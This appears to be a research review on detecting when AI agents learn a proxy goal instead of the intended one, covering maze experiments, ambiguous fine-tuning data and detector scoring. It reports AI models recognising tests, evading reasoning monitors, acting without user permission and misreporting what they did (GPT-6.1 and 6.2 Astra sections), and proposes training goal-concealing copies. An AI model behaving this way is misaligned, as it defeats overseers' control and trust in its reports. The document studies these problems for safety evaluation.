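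Under ordinary training, which draws levels at random from the mixture, agents in the corner and keys environments pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 percent of levels were separating. In the dish environment, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. A few varied levels are evidently not always enough, although they were in CoinRun.

The researchers compared this with training that minimizes *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the policy's return. Suppose 1 level in 100 has its cheese away from the corner, and a policy that always goes to the corner gets a return of 1 on the other 99 levels and 0 on this one. Its average return is 0.99, so a training method that stops within 0.01 of the best average may settle on it. But its regret is 1 on that level and 0 on the others, so a program that picks training levels for their high regret will keep picking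 that level, and the policy can reduce its regret only by going to the cheese.

The study proves both halves of this argument for an idealized learner. If the share of separating levels is no larger than training's margin of error, ordinary training may produce a policy with the wrong goal. If a policy can observe the whole level and its worst-case regret is within some margin of the minimum, its return is within the same margin of the best possible on any mixture of levels.

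All the regret-based methods avoided the wrong goal in the corner maze when 1 percent of levels were separating. The best method, which also edits levels to make new ones and calculates the best possible return exactly, did well in all three environments at every nonzero share of separating levels, down to 0.001 percent. But most training algorithms have to estimate the best possible return from the best result so far. In keys and chests, the level-editing method with estimated returns did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely did well on separating levels by luck, so the estimate was probably too low and the method overlooked them.

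High regret is a warning sign to observers outside the agent, since it shows that the policy could have done much better by the designers' standard. However, measuring regret requires the correct reward on the separating levels, so finding one of these levels already resolves the ambiguity. The researchers suggest that future work could treat the intended goal as unknown on those levels. For now, the gridworlds are better suited to measuring how much evidence a detector needs. Testers could give it the training record at each share and see when it first reports two goals. They could also use a set of 122 corner mazes with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. Any change in the detector's response across this set must be due to the cheese position.

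### Does the training history predict the goal?

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* examines how well someone who knows only how an agent trained could predict its goal. A maze agent trained only on a red cross could have learned to pursue "red things", "crosses" or "any object". Some agents had one or two rounds of training, and others trained with a distractor, an object that earned no reward. The main analysis covers the 108 agents without distractors, and the prediction method uses all 298. The tests used the 276 pairs of objects mentioned earlier.

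The prediction method gives each colour and shape a value and simulates training in small steps that raise the value of the target. Raising one feature's value also changes the values of others, by amounts that the researchers fitted to the data. The method uses the same 57 fitted numbers for every agent. For an agent that trained only on red crosses and then encountered a blue cross and a red ring, it predicts that the agent will reach the cross first roughly 58 percent of the time, the ring first 9 percent of the time and neither 33 percent of the time.

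Where an agent had a clear preference, the method predicted the preferred object 87.7 percent of the time, or 79.0 percent on a measure that excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices (where 0 is a perfect match) was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for random guessing and 0.20 for a version based only on the last stage of training. Fitting scores directly to each agent's behaviour still gave a divergence of 0.09, so little was left to explain. A version that did not use the order of the stages scored almost as well as the full method.

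This helps an outside detector that reads the training record. One agent's record isn't enough to tell which goal it learned, but a method fitted to hundreds of similar agents can produce a good guess. The guess may be less reliable than it looks, because the study trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that the seed alone can change the goal. All the agents also shared a network design and training algorithm.

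### Fine-tuning data that fit two rules

Similar tests exist for language models, though they were not designed to measure detection. The simplest is AmbiMath, a set of 200 examples from *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026). Each example has two numbers and an answer that is 2 more than the first and 2 less than the second, such as 8 and 12 with the answer 10. Given 17 and 5, a model that learned to add 2 to the first number answers 19, and one that learned to subtract 2 from the second answers 3.

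After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave the first-number answer to 65.3 percent of such questions and the second-number answer to 34.7 percent. The researchers then added two sentences to the training objective. The first said which number mattered, and the second described the wrong rule, which training pushed the model away from. The model followed the intended rule at least 96.3 percent of the time, whichever number they chose, even without the first sentence at test time. Testers can therefore use the same examples to train models on either rule, and they know the right answer for each.

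Averaging the two numbers also gives the right answer in every training example, and for 17 and 5 it gives 11. The fine-tuned model apparently never averaged them, since the two percentages add up to 100. A detector that suggested the average would still be right about the ambiguity, but a test that recognized only the other two rules would mark it wrong.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test about values in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained one model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by American values. They then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The conversations alone fit either explanation, or no preference beyond cheese. Each model extended the explanation from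 its documents to new subjects. The affordability model preferred cheaper art and transport, and the other endorsed more pro-American political positions.

A detector that read only the cheese conversations would give the same report on both models, so this pair could show whether a detector gets any information from the model itself. But the effect may not last through further training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later reasoning training.

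An older test, from *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), puts the ambiguity in the prompt instead of the training. For instance, every positive text in the prompt might be a restaurant review and every negative one a film review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. The model is then tested on texts where the two readings disagree, and its score is its accuracy on one reading minus its accuracy on the other. This measures which reading the model favours, but not whether it recognises that both are possible.

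Gao and colleagues also have a task in which following the proxy would matter more in real life. A model chooses among five diagnoses for a synthetic patient after reading someone's early suggestion, which was right in 70 percent of the training cases that included one. With plain fine-tuning, the model was right 65.8 percent of the time without a suggestion and 37.0 percent of the time with a misleading one. Because the suggestion was often wrong, the training data do not fit the two goals equally well, but the test could show whether a detector gives a warning before the model chooses a diagnosis.

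### Scoring a detector

The basic score in the CoinRun studies and YRC-Bench weighs the agent's return against how often it asks for help, so it measures whether the help was worth requesting. To tell whether the detector recognized an ambiguous goal, testers also need the share of separating levels it flags and the share of ordinary levels it flags by mistake.

Those rates depend on which cases the test includes. In the cheese maze, a good test would have at least these six:

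| Agent | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese in the corner, new wall colours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with cheese in the corner | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| Trained with cheese anywhere | No flag | No flag | No flag |

A detector that only reacted to unfamiliar images would fail in the right-hand column, and one that only reacted to cheese in unusual places would fail on the agent trained with cheese anywhere.

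Timing needs a separate score. Suppose a mouse has learned to go to the corner, and the cheese is elsewhere in 20 of 100 test levels. Cheese earns 1 point, and each flag costs 0.05 points and brings in an expert who finishes the level. A late detector raises a flag only when the mouse is standing in the corner with no cheese. An early detector raises a flag at the first junction, but it misses 2 of the 20 separating levels and gives false alarms on 8 of the 80 ordinary ones. In a second version of the test, the corner holds a trap whenever the cheese is elsewhere, and stepping on it ends the level and costs 1 point:

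| Detector | Separating levels flagged before the corner | Average score, harmless corner | Average score, trap in the corner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Late | 0 of 20 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Early | 18 of 20 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

With a harmless corner, the late detector has the best return, catches every separating level and never gives a false alarm, but with the trap it is no better than having no detector. A test should therefore record the last moment at which an overseer could still reach the intended goal without loss, and count only flags raised before then. In gridworlds, testers can calculate this moment exactly because a standard algorithm finds the best route from every square.

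The hardest thing to score is whether the detector can name the alternative goal. Comparing its answer with a list penalizes correct answers that the testers missed, such as taking the average in AmbiMath. It is fairer to let the detector propose any goal. The testers then confirm that the goal would have earned the same reward throughout training, and they build a new situation in which it calls for a different action from the intended goal. A proposal that passes both checks is a real ambiguity, even if nobody had thought of it. To find out whether the agent learned this goal, the testers can run the agent in several such situations and see whether the goal predicts its actions.

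## What would show that detection works in more capable systems?

A detector that can identify the alternative goal in a small maze may fail on a system that plans, writes code and has learned a great deal about people. Greater capability could make detection easier or harder. A more capable model represents more of the world, so it is less likely to lack a concept such as the coin, and it has learned more about what people usually mean. But it also pursues a proxy goal more competently, and it may recognize a test and behave differently during it.

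A more capable agent needs a better detector. Suppose an agent with a harmful proxy goal succeeds in doing the harm in 30 percent of the situations where that goal diverges from the intended one, and its detector misses 20 percent of those situations. If the agent's success is independent of the detector's misses, harm follows in 6 percent of them. If a more capable successor succeeds in 90 percent, harm follows in 9 percent even if its detector misses only 10 percent.

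A model that knows what people usually mean can also miss an ambiguity. If it heads for the coin because coins matter in most games, it would get CoinRun right without noticing that the training levels were consistent with either reaching the coin or reaching the wall. It would be just as confident that the coin was the goal in a game whose designers wanted it to reach the wall.

### Two ways to judge confidence

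Most of the evidence on trends concerns confidence about factual questions. A model is *calibrated* if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent are right. Its confidence *predicts correctness* if right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. A model can have either property without the other. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

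| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 1 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers. For model B, it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers need checking. Flagging answers with confidence below 0.85 would catch all of model B's mistakes, even though the model is badly overconfident.

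*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that calibration improved with model size. The models tested were mostly *base models*, which have had only pretraining, with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They were also better at judging their own answers, and this skill seemed to improve faster with size than the quality of the answers did.

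In 14 chat-tuned models, by contrast, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) found no clear link between accuracy and calibration (the correlation was −0.21, which could easily be chance). But *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* also reports a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC for predicting correctness. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, had an average AUROC of 0.86, while Falcon 7B, the least accurate, was barely above chance at 0.52. There were exceptions, such as SOLAR 10.7B, which answered more questions correctly than Llama 3 8B but had an AUROC of 0.60 against Llama's 0.71. In the later version, which covers 15 models, Plaut reports that correctness prediction improves with capability in base models too.

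The improvement in base models may depend on the lettered options. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that when base models write free text, their miscalibration shrinks very slowly with scale. At the measured rate, cutting the error by a factor of 10 would take a dataset 10 billion times as large. Calibration on code seemed to improve with scale. An agent deciding what to do next is usually doing something closer to writing free text than to picking a letter.

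Calibration may also improve without models getting better at recognizing when they could be wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that models' median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, and that larger models were better calibrated only because they got more answers right. For example, if a small model and a larger one both always claim to be 90 percent sure, but the small one is right 55 percent of the time and the larger one 85 percent, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 35 points to 5. Yet neither model expresses more doubt about hard questions than easy ones.

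### From facts to goals

Even a model whose confidence reliably predicted its factual mistakes might not detect that it had learned the wrong goal. Its training data may contain the answer to a factual question, but an ambiguous training signal contains nothing that favours the intended goal over the proxy.

The intended goal may be missing from the options the agent considers. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the lettered answer options with "none of the above", models' accuracy and calibration both fell significantly. The models had to recognize when a list lacked the right answer, which is close to what an agent must do if its candidate goals are all wrong.

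A model's ability to judge its own uncertainty also transfers imperfectly to unfamiliar tasks. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate whether it would answer a question correctly. When the model was trained on trivia, its estimates still helped to separate the mathematics and code questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks.

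Corrections to confidence have the same weakness. A common correction divides the log-odds of each confidence by a constant, the *temperature*, which developers choose using questions with known answers. In the 2026 study of small models, the best temperature for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was 0.97 on school science questions, which leaves confidence almost unchanged. On questions about common misconceptions it was 8.94, which turns a confidence of 95 percent into about 58 percent. Developers who had only the science questions would not have known that the model needed a correction on the misconception questions.

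Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh needed only 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold below which a model should decline to answer. For a learned goal, the labels would have to come from situations where the candidate goals diverge.

A wrong learned goal also affects every situation where it diverges from the intended one, whereas a model that gets one trivia question wrong may still get the next one right. A detector that misses a wrong goal once may therefore well miss it every time.

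### Models that recognize a test

If a model can tell when it is being tested, it may ask for help in tests and act alone elsewhere. Suppose a model always asks when it recognizes a test and asks in half of all other cases. A model that recognizes 20 percent of tests will ask in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 percent of them, and a more capable model that recognizes 80 percent will ask in 90 percent. Asking will appear to improve with capability, even though both models ask only half the time in real use.

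Recent models give some reason to worry about this. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. OpenAI says the two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading and infers from the similar scores that developers are losing ground. That inference is uncertain because a model can recognize a test and still behave as it would elsewhere.

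OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. A model with this ability might also evade a detector that looks for doubt in what it writes before it acts. A detector that uses only the training record would not have this problem, because the record is the same whether or not the model thinks someone is watching.

Testers can estimate the distortion by running each situation in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one built to look like ordinary work. If the model asks much more often in the first version, its score there is inflated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related exercise that simulates the company's own traffic in Codex, its programming tool, to forecast misaligned behaviour. But a model may recognize a simulation too, so equal scores on the two versions would not prove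 that recognition had no effect.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, OpenAI's researchers found two problems. First, the model sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Second, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

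The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the *Journal*'s text, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task runs into obstacles. So a model can become more capable while becoming less likely to stop and ask.

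This may be goal misgeneralization, but that is a guess, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. Training that rewards finished tasks could fit both "finish the task within the user's limits" and "finish the task" if the limits rarely got in the way. The model may have failed to register that it lacked permission, or it may have registered this and carried on. It may also have misread a vague instruction.

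The case shows that tests before release can catch a model overstepping its limits. But OpenAI's testers knew what they were looking for, so it is not evidence that anyone could find an ambiguity nobody had anticipated. The published accounts also do not describe any warning from the model itself. To look for one, researchers could replay the runs in which the model overstepped, stopping just before the unauthorized step. They could then compare its written reasoning and activations with those from matched runs in which the user had allowed the same step. A consistent difference would be a signal that a detector could use.

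Later releases show no clear trend. According to OpenAI, as reported in Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about what blocked it. GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter Sol more often omit obstacles from their reports. Successive releases differ in training as well as capability, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capability.

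Developers can also change how often a model asks questions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, and to ask only when, for example, the scope changes greatly or the next step is irreversible. Like the prompt about a busy executive, these prompts can reduce the number of questions regardless of what ambiguity the model has noticed.

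### A programme of evidence

A convincing test would have to rule out the ways in which detection can look better than it is. Several existing studies meet one of the requirements, but none of those in the table meets them all:

| Requirement | What it rules out | A study that comes close | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant ambiguities with a known alternative, and include unambiguous controls | Counting a habit of asking as detection | Gao and colleagues | It planted two rules but tested no detector |
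| Hide the intended goal and the divergence from the detector's builders | A detector designed around the answer | Marks and colleagues | It hid a planted objective, not an ambiguity |
| Count only flags raised before the harmful act | Alarms that go off at the wall | Trinh and colleagues | The one detector that flagged the coin in time had trained on the altered levels |
| Include proxies that do real damage in the test | Rules that work only because mistakes are free | Bonagiri and colleagues | The ambiguity was in the instructions |
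| Compare obvious tests with realistic work | Good behaviour that appears only in tests | OpenAI's simulation of Codex traffic | It forecasts misbehaviour, not detection |
| Repeat the test on models of increasing size | Trusting a result from one size | Plaut and colleagues | It concerned factual answers |

To combine these requirements, researchers could train an agent to clear out a simulated company's files. Every file it should delete in training is both a draft and more than a year old, and every file it should keep is neither, so "delete drafts" and "delete old files" fit the training data equally well. In the test, the agent finds the only copy of a signed contract from three years ago. If it has learned to delete old files, it will destroy the contract, so flagging the ambiguity counts only if the agent does it before the delete command. Control agents would train on the same task,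 but with old contracts among the files to keep.

In a second version, the company has a legal duty to erase everything after a year, so "delete old files" is the intended goal. An agent that has learned to delete drafts would destroy a document that someone started yesterday. The test needs both versions because a model could do well on one by guessing what companies usually want. The training files are the same in both, so to do well on both, the model has to flag that the goal is unclear.

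People not involved in building the detector would write the ambiguities. The builders would receive the trained agents and, if their method needs it, the training record. They would have to finalize the detector and its threshold before anyone ran the separating situations. Otherwise, they could tune the detector to respond to contracts, much as some detectors in the quirky-model experiments responded to a name.

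The number of separate ambiguities a detector is tested on matters more than the number of situations. The 1,000 seeds in the CoinRun study all tested one ambiguity. If a detector catches all of 20 independently chosen ambiguities, its miss rate on ambiguities of that kind could be as high as 14 percent (at 95 percent confidence). To show that the rate is below 1 percent, it would have to catch 299 in a row.

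To measure the effect of scale, researchers should keep the training method the same, vary the size of the model, and compare detectors at the same false alarm rate. Suppose a small model flags 40 percent of the ambiguous tasks and 5 percent of the controls, while a large one flags 70 and 35 percent. If the warning scores follow bell curves of equal width, the large model is worse at telling ambiguous tasks from controls, because raising its threshold until it flags only 5 percent of the controls would leave it catching about 23 percent of the ambiguous tasks.

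The researchers could then predict the largest model's detection rate from the smaller models' results and record the prediction before testing it. If such predictions held across several increases in size, that would be some reason to expect the next one to hold too. It would be a weaker reason if the next model were the first that could work out that a flag might lead people to change its goal. To prepare for that, the researchers should also train some copies at each size to conceal their goal, as AuditBench trained its models not to confess. A detector that relies on the agent's own questions would probably fail on these copies, and the test would show how much an outside detector could still catch.
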